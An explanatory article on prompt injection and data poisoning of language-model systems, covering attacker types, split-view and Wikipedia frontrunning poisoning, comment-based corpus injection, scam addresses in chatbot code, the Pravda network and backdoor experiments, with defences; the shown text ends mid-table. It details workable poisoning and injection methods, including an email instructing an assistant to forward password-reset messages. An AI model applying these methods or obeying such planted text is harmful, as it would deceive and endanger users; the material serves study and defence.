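# Prompt injection and data poisoning across the AI development pipeline

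## How a language model system is built and where outsiders' text enters it

Data poisoning and prompt injection are attacks on systems that use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and email agents. In both, an outsider plants text that the system later takes in. In data poisoning, the attacker places chosen examples in the model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the text reaches a model already in use, which follows it as an instruction even though the attacker has no authority to give one.

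A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. The result depends on its weights (billions of numbers set during training) and its context (the text it is currently processing). Few products consist of a model alone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, document search, memory, tools, plug-ins and human operators as parts of one system, and divide its life into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also arranges its taxonomy of attacks by stage. The stage largely determines who can insert text, who might notice it and how much effect it can have. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

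Suppose a company sells software teams an assistant that reads and drafts their email, searches their documents, and writes and runs code in their repositories.

### Training the model

Building the training corpus begins with a crawler, a program that downloads public web pages in bulk. The developer adds code repositories and public datasets, then removes duplicates, filters for quality and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual sequence. Anyone who can publish a web page or contribute to a public repository can write text that enters the corpus at this step. Software does most of the checking because the corpus is too large for staff to read, and a filter that looks for duplicates and bad prose can easily pass a well-written page with a hidden purpose.

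In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. No new outside text enters at this stage, but each collected document changes the weights slightly, and nobody can later remove its influence simply by deleting the document.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good answers. Employees and contractors write some of these pairs, other models generate some, and some come from public collections. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that Hugging Face, the largest public repository of its kind, hosts over 100,000 datasets. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than a web corpus, so people can at least read samples.

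Preference training comes next. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The outsiders at this stage are the raters and, if the developer trains on feedback from buttons in the product, ordinary users. A developer can compare raters with one another to look for dishonest ones, but honest raters also disagree, which makes a dishonest one harder to detect.

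In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score. For the assistant's coding tasks, the score might depend on whether a program passes its tests. The tasks include text from outsiders, in the repositories, bug reports and web pages that the model reads during training. The scoring program checks the outcome of the task but usually doesn't check where that text came from.

### Running the model

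The company that sells the assistant may not have trained the model. It may have downloaded the weights from others, along with the code that loads them, the tokenizer files that convert text into tokens, and perhaps an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one job. A digital signature can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but a reviewer cannot read weights the way one reads source code, because they are only numbers.

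A deployed assistant needs facts that were not in its training data, such as last week's email. It gets them from a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents. Software searches the store for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Anyone who can email the user or edit a shared document can therefore add text to the store, often without anyone reviewing it. *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts by Willison (2025), describes a chatbot that someone built on the documentation for Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil. The search had retrieved a sample prompt about pretending to be one from the release notes, and the model followed it, although nobody had intended an attack.

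The live prompt combines text from all these authors. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, the retrieved passages and descriptions of the available tools. Developers intend the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes as placing system instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in third-party content. Under this ranking, an email may supply information for the task, and even guidance on how to do it, but it cannot authorise a departure from what the user asked. Tool descriptions are harder to place because some come from the developer and others from outsiders. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of injection attacks, generally gives them high authority, except when they arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools.

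No mechanism in the system enforces the ranking. All the text sits in one context window, and the model resolves conflicts by habits learned in training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) compares this arrangement to the "confused deputy" of older computer security, a program with legitimate powers that uses them on behalf of someone who has none.

The assistant is also an agent, a model that runs in a loop and can act through tools. The model writes a request, for example to open a web page or run a test, and the surrounding software carries it out. The result is added to the context, and the model continues. Each result can contain an outsider's words, such as in a page, an error message or a comment in borrowed code. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can affect which tool the model picks next, the values it passes to that tool and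 how it interprets earlier results. The remaining checks are permission settings and, for some actions, the user's approval. Blocking outside text is hardly an option, because the customer bought the assistant to read mail and web pages.

### Poisoning, backdoors and the success rate

Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "poisoning" for two situations. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim uses its own procedure to train a model on it. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training itself and hands over a finished model. The assistant's maker faces data poisoning if it trains a model itself, and may face either kind if it downloads one.

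Many poisoning attacks aim to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (the payload) that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, an attacker could add code samples to the training data in which an odd comment always precedes an insecure function. The comment would be the trigger and the insecure function the payload. Without the comment, the model would write ordinary code and pass its tests. An attacker can also do without a trigger and tamper only with the answers to questions on, say, one political topic. Ordinary users would then set off the behaviour by asking about that topic.

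The technique came to language models from classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories. Fendley and colleagues trace the first poisoning of a deep neural network to 2017, when Gu and colleagues put digital stickers on stop signs in training images to cause specific misclassifications. By 2020, Kurita and colleagues were using the meaningless string "cf" as a trigger in text. Classifier errors are easy to count, but for free-form answers the standard measure depends on judging whether each answer shows the payload.

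The measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Let T be the function that adds the trigger to an input, M the trained model, and φ a scorer that returns 1 if the output shows the payload and 0 if it does not. Over n test inputs x₁ to xₙ,

ASR = (1/n) · Σ φ(M(T(xᵢ))).

For an injection, T inserts the attacker's text into an email or web page instead. For backdoors, researchers also report how well the model performs on clean inputs, because a visibly damaged model would arouse suspicion.

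The rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. An attack that works with probability p on one try works at least once in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 2% rate becomes about 87% over a hundred tries. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual figure may be lower if a prompt that failed once keeps failing, or much higher if the attacker learns from each failure. This is why it is important to test against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or optimises for the specific defence under test.

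### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an order to ignore the directions above it, even when a longer prompt warned the model about such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types part of a database command where a name should go, the website pastes it into its own command, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries are a good remedy because they send the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architectures then in use.

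Goodside typed his attack himself, which makes it direct prompt injection. The attacker is the user, who may give the assistant ordinary instructions but has no authority to cancel the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attack is in content that the model reads for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this as a separate threat. For example, a stranger might send a user an email that tells the assistant to forward all password-reset messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads that instruction along with the rest of the mail. The user has done nothing unusual and may never see the planted text.

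Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to make a model break its own safety rules, for instance to get instructions for making a weapon. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and researchers have not agreed on how to distinguish them. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) classes a user's order to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt as direct injection, while *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists orders to ignore previous instructions among the early jailbreaks.

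*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a cleaner test for distinguishing jailbreaks from direct injections. Let O be the set of objectives that an agent may pursue in at least one context. A user is attempting a jailbreak if their objective is outside O, and a direct injection if it is in O but conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. For example, revealing a firm's pricing algorithm might be proper in an internal audit, but giving instructions for weaponising anthrax is never proper. An agent could therefore resist every jailbreak and still reveal the pricing algorithm when it shouldn't. The test's weakness is that somebody has to specify O, which is hard for a general-purpose assistant.

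*SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, which is to override a trusted instruction. By these definitions, the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. If a customer tricks a support bot into recommending a competitor, that is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the bot has broken no safety rule. A harmful request to a model with no system prompt may be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection, because there is no trusted instruction to override. An attack that overrides safety rules in a developer's system prompt can be both.

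Willison insists on the distinction because it has a practical use. A detector trained on jailbreaks may stop a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story but let through a polite instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them. The polite instruction contains nothing harmful in itself and is an attack only because an outsider wrote it.

### What poisoning and injection have in common

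Poisoning and indirect injection both let an unvetted author influence the system's behaviour. The same public web page could serve for either, depending on whether a crawler collects it for training or a running agent reads it. Poisoning changes the model's weights, so it affects every user's conversations whenever the trigger or topic comes up, until someone retrains or replaces the model. Injection changes only the current context and ends with the session unless something stores it. Greshake and colleagues described attacks that copy an injection into an assistant's memory so that it returns in later sessions, but even then the weights are unchanged, and deleting the stored text removes the cause.

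Poisoning and injection also involve different work. A poisoner has to act before training and may wait months to learn whether the attack worked, while an injector can often test an attack on a public copy of the product and revise it the same day. Greshake and colleagues saw similarities between injection and backdoors but judged that injection takes less skill and money and almost no knowledge of the model.

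People use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that "poisoning" may refer to training data, retrieval stores, tool descriptions, memory or even monitoring logs. Text in a retrieval store does not change the model's weights. It is an indirect injection if it contains an instruction that the model obeys. Text that contains only a false statement, which the model repeats, is misinformation, and a defence that looks for instructions will not detect it.

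### What each attacker can do

An attack is a realistic threat only if its assumptions about the attacker are realistic. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven types of attacker by what each can access.

| Attacker | Assumed powers | Where this touches the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus attacker | Influences pretraining, instruction, preference or evaluation data | Crawl, fine-tuning sets, ratings |
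| Fine-tuning attacker | Supplies fine-tuning data, adapters or model updates | Post-training, downloaded add-ons |
| Supply-chain attacker | Tampers with model files, tokenizers, software packages, plug-ins or tool manifests | Packaging, tools |
| External-content attacker | Controls pages, emails, tickets or repositories that the system may later read | Retrieval store, tool results |
| Prompting user | Sends prompts and sees outputs; may know the model family, but not hidden prompts or weights | Live prompt |
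| Adaptive querier | Sends many queries and optimises on the responses | Live prompt |
| Insider | Has privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores or deployment settings | Any stage the job gives access to |

The same attacker can move between rows of the table. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an adversary who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access. Experiments sometimes give the attacker more knowledge than the table does. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. This assumption lets researchers test whether the attack works at all, but someone who only edits a web page would not normally know the procedure.

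## Getting planted text into a training corpus

Research on data poisoning often assumes that the attacker can already alter the training data. An outsider first has to get text into that data, usually without knowing which pages a developer will use. The simplest approach is to publish a page and wait for a crawler. Many developers build on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the public web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages, grows by 3 to 5 billion each month, and includes nothing from behind a login. The crawler only samples the web, so it may never visit the attacker's page, and if it does, the developer's filters may still discard the page. An attacker can improve the odds by taking over a page that a dataset is certain to include, or by planting text on so many pages that some of it gets through.

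### Buying expired web addresses

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption. Developers download the content themselves, because sharing it directly would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. The content at an address can change while the list stays the same. An attacker can therefore replace the content after the maintainer has compiled the list, and anyone who downloads the dataset later receives something the maintainer never saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this attack split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

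An attacker can plant material in a training corpus without breaking into a website, by buying expired domains that the dataset still links to. Domain names are rented, and anyone can register one after its owner stops paying. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets, three of labelled faces and seven of captioned pictures, in May and August 2022. At July 2023 prices, they could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M for $60. Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains on it had lapsed.

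An attacker who buys expired domains listed in a dataset can reach only people who download the dataset after the purchase. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests that arrived, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if it fetched at least 90% of the addresses they controlled for that dataset, and still recorded over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images for each target (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained an image model on the result. The model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label for 60% of the targets. In a second test, a safety filter flagged a harmless picture as indecent for 90% of the targets. The team also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed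 owners and begun serving different images, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

The defence is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that will differ if the file is changed at all. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. By 2024, the maintainers of six datasets had added SHA-256 hashes of the image contents: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download program, but three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper had no such hashes.

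Checking images against hashes can catch tampering, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, since websites routinely resize and re-encode their pictures. A developer who enforced the check would lose about two thirds of the dataset, and the maintainers of LAION-400M made it optional. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes them. When reviewers of their paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, Carlini and colleagues replied that this described every large dataset of the past decade. Even a strict hash only shows that the content hasn't changed since the maintainer listed it. If the attacker already controlled the page at that point, the poisoned version will match.

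### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and instead publishes snapshots of all its articles. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes the edit shortly before the snapshot program copies the article. Editors may revert it within the hour, but the snapshot keeps the poisoned version.

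The attack depends on knowing when the program will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues found that English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day to finish. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady speed. The timing of one snapshot therefore predicts the next. If t₀ is the start of the new snapshot and t₀′ the start of the previous one, and the program reached article i at time tᵢ′ last time, it will reach it this time at about

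tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′).

Wikipedia publishes the start times but not tᵢ′. The attacker can estimate tᵢ′ from the public edit history by checking which edits to neighbouring articles made it into the previous snapshot and which came too late.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time a Wikipedia edit to within about an hour of when the snapshot program copies the article. About 32% of the reversions in their records took longer than that. An edit fails if someone reverts it before the article is copied, or if it is made afterward. With the best timing, an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The researchers calculated this from 18 months of edit history and made no edits themselves. Bans and limits on rapid editing would make an attack on that many articles unlikely to succeed, but an attacker interested in only a few could try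 each one several times. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because their snapshots finish faster and more predictably. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest rate was 25.3%.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, which would force the attacker to keep an edit in place for the whole snapshot. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. A more thorough option is to delay each snapshot and apply corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Lengthening this delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps much with articles that few people watch, or with false statements that look plausible to a moderator. An attacker with many accounts could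 also keep restoring an edit. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure.

### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and many of those let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much text an attacker could get into a corpus by having bots post comments across the web. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts the text, that the crawler and text extractor pick it up, and that the developer's filters keep it:

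P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 Common Crawl archive, of which 3.4% had comments. For the second, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in the archived pages with their own text and ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3, which kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. They then applied the Dolma 3 filters. Simple rules on length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of these pages, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that were left.

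Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13% per attempt, an attacker who wants 250 documents to survive would need to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts fail because the page has no comment section, so the attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments, which a bot could easily do.

The estimate may understate the number of pages an attacker must try, because the 3.4% includes pages that display comments but don't let strangers post. In a larger count from the same crawl, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments had forms that worked without an account. If the bots can use only those forms, the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so their figures don't account for spam filters or for moderators who delete a comment before the crawler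 arrives. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the crawler never visits a page. However, an attacker who commented only on English pages would avoid most of the losses at the language check, which could cut the number of attempts by more than half.

The quality filters offer little protection because they evaluate the page as a whole, and a short comment barely changes a long article. Pages with planted text survived filtering slightly less often than pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%), a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. Deduplication had no effect on survival in their test because it removes duplicate documents, and pages with different articles are not duplicates even when they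 contain the same comment.

Advertisers can buy space on many sites through an automated exchange without each site's approval, but this failed as a way to plant text. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the code that fetches the adverts. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in over a million advertising slots in the archive, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the adverts appeared, but three quarters of the slots held frames that browsers isolate from the surrounding page, so their contents did not enter its text. A few slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which a site's owner has to approve.

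### Poison that survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove poison that had passed the other filters. They planted four kinds of text, each in 257 to 310 documents, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share surviving |
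|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the question | Repeated text | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | Trigger | 6.7% |
| | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than its rival | Claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the odd strings but kept the claims, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning and drops text that has none. Rewriting is therefore a useful defence against backdoors with meaningless triggers but a poor one against propaganda or product promotion. The result also weakens the argument from 250 documents. That number comes from backdoor experiments, and rewriting a corpus would remove most triggers of the kind tested here. The backdoor experiments also do not establish that 250 copies of an ordinary claim would have a comparable effect.

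Graf and colleagues suggest that text extractors could drop comments or filter them more strictly than the main article. Dropping them would close this route but also lose useful discussion, such as corrections under a tutorial. A developer could also give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. The comparison would miss comments posted before the first crawl. Websites can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. A few companies could make a large difference, since WordPress alone appeared on 85% of the pages with comments.

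### Scam addresses in code written by chatbots

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on the trading site pump.fun. The site had no official trading API, and ChatGPT's script sent the user's private key to a scam service that claimed to offer one. The user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the script. The scammers had posted documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

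Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, investigated whether this was an isolated case. They collected 28,570 pages that were still accessible from two public databases of scam addresses. They had language models read these pages and write programming requests that the pages might answer. The researchers sent about 265,000 of these requests to four models released by early 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3), without web search, and checked every address in the resulting code against three commercial detectors. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

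The requests were written to match scam pages, so an ordinary programmer would not see that rate. Many requests also contained the scam address, which a model could copy without having seen it in training. Requests that don't mention an address are therefore better evidence about the training data. Chen and colleagues built a deliberately difficult benchmark of 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed, and 1,035 of these named no scam site. On the full benchmark, seven other models released in 2025 produced malicious code for between 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 47.3% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of requests. On the 1,035 requests without an address, those two models' rates were about 14% and 49%. Gemini's rate was lower in large part because it refused to answer 40% of the benchmark.

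Chen and colleagues conclude that scam pages have contaminated training data on a large scale. This is the most likely explanation for much of what they found, but they inferred it from the models' answers because the companies do not publish their training data. A model can also make up a plausible address that happens to belong to a scammer. The results do not show that the scammers meant to target language models, since the same documentation would also deceive people who found it through a search engine.

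Removing pages with known scam addresses before training would leave a large gap. When requests named no scam site, the models still produced 1,853 malicious domains, and 1,105 of them were missing from the two databases that Chen and colleagues had started from. General safety filters missed most of the malicious programs (OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%), presumably because the code looks ordinary apart from the address. Chen and colleagues recommend checking each address against scam lists before the user sees the code. These lists can be newer than the training data, though they still miss scams that nobody has reported.

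### The Pravda network

The clearest suspected case of text mass-produced for language models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites also known as Portal Kombat. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, the French agency VIGINUM exposed over 190 of these sites in February 2024, and the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Later investigators concluded that its main purpose was apparently to flood training data rather than attract human readers, a tactic they called "LLM grooming". A 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses.

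The audit doesn't show how the stories reached the chatbots. They may have been in the training data, or the chatbots may have found them through live web search while answering. Blocking the sites would keep the stories out of search results but would not change what a model has already learned.

Research on other state-backed media suggests that both routes are possible. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models state media articles while asking about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country the articles came from, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. For training, Li and colleagues cite Waight and colleagues, who found that models became more favourable to the Chinese government after further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. *SWARM* (2026) collected search results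 for twenty Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, and 15% of the 2,183 pages it kept came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda. Everyday searches would presumably return fewer such pages, because these searches were about the narratives themselves.

Even if Common Crawl had collected all 3.6 million of the network's articles, they would have made up at most about 0.01% of a year's new pages. Unlike a meaningless trigger, a false story about a widely reported war also has to compete with accurate coverage in the same corpus. Search seems the easier route, because a single article can affect an answer if it ranks highly for an obscure question. Auditors could test this by repeating their questions with search switched off. They could also ask about stories that first appeared after a model's training data ended, which the model could repeat only by finding them through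 search.

### Choosing which sources to trust

*TildeOpen LLM* removed domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, from its training data and filtered Russian-language pages by topic. A list of banned domains is easy to apply and works well against sites that investigators have already identified, but it misses new domains and the same stories on other unlisted sites.

A developer could trust a claim only if many independent sites repeat it. Carlini and colleagues suggest something similar for captioned images, so that an attacker would need to control many sites, but the Pravda network already has over 190. Deduplication reduces the weight of repeated articles, but only if the copies are nearly identical and the developer checks for them across the whole corpus. FineWeb, a widely used set of training corpora, is deduplicated only within each crawl. Li and colleagues found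 118 million state media articles in it and estimated that deduplicating across crawls would have left 58 million.

The choice of sources also depends on what is available. In English FineWeb, state media accounted for only 0.19% of pages in 2025, but the proportion of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise since 2024 to independent public broadcasters and other publishers blocking crawlers, while most controlled outlets continued to allow them. The problem is larger in languages with little text online. State media supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and over half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets. Excluding controlled outlets would remove a noticeable part of an already small corpus.

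## What planted documents do to a pretrained model

Recent experiments suggest that a small, roughly constant number of planted documents can put a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker must plant a certain percentage of the corpus, which would protect large models because they train on more text. A few hundred documents are a tiny fraction of a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. The evidence on harmful payloads is thinner and partly contradictory, and much depends on whether the effect survives post-training.

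### How a model learns a trigger

During pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of prediction error called the loss,

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is high when the model did not expect that token.

Suppose a planted document contains ordinary prose, then a rare trigger, then gibberish. The model gives the gibberish a low probability, so the loss is high and training adjusts the weights substantially. If this made gibberish more likely everywhere, the loss on clean documents would rise, and training on them would soon reverse the change. An increase that applies only after the trigger doesn't raise that loss, because clean documents don't contain the trigger. Each further example strengthens the link between the trigger and gibberish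 while ordinary behaviour stays much the same.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, saw signs of this narrowing. Just after poisoning, one of their models sometimes reacted to strings that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text removed almost all of these reactions but weakened the real backdoor only slowly. The model then scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

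### A fixed number of documents

Earlier experiments set the amount of poisoned data as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million, far more than most attackers could plant.

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. In their main experiment, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a given computing budget. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. They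 ran each combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it directly in a pretrained model, without first training it to hold a conversation. A website owner could include the trigger in their pages to sabotage any backdoored model that retrieves them.

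They measured it by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1% per token. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

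With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the team halved or doubled the clean text for the 600-million-parameter model, it still produced gibberish after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

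The number varied somewhat between models. Charts published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was a partner in the study, show the 7B and 13B models starting to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model took 150 to 250. The smallest model also showed the weakest effect at the end of the 250-document runs. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which might offset the diluting effect of the extra clean text in their training data.

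In experiments that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. This time the backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many fell in the same batch (the group of samples used for one update of the weights). Souly and colleagues suspect that learning a backdoor takes a minimum number of separate updates on poisoned samples. An attacker whose documents are scattered across a huge corpus would get these separate updates automatically.

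The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the payload and on how the samples are arranged in batches. When the team fed Pythia batches made up entirely of poison, the switch to German became reliable after four batches, or about 4,000 samples. The same was true at three points in the original training run, the last of which came after four times as much clean text as the first.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

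Souly and colleagues then poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant that already refused harmful requests. In the poisoned samples, a harmful request ended with the trigger and received a harmful answer. An equal number of samples paired harmful requests without the trigger with refusals, and the remainder were harmless. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed. The researchers fitted a curve to the results,

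ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples. On this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit about as well, so the curve is better evidence of the weak dependence on n than of the exact numbers.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through its public interface, behaved similarly. The attack that made the model switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Lowering its multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

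The order of the data also mattered. If the poisoned samples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. Poisoned pretraining data always comes first in this sense, because the developer then trains the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training of their gibberish models, and Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Anthropic also thinks the finding helps attackers less than it might appear to, because their main difficulty is getting any page into the corpus, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

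### Which effects survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues had already tested this with larger doses. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using the open OLMo project's code. The poison imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Since an outsider would not know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, they used the formats of five other models. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

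They planted four behaviours separately, each with 0.1% of the tokens:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Did not persist as a working jailbreak |
| Preferring one product or false fact over another | No | Persisted |

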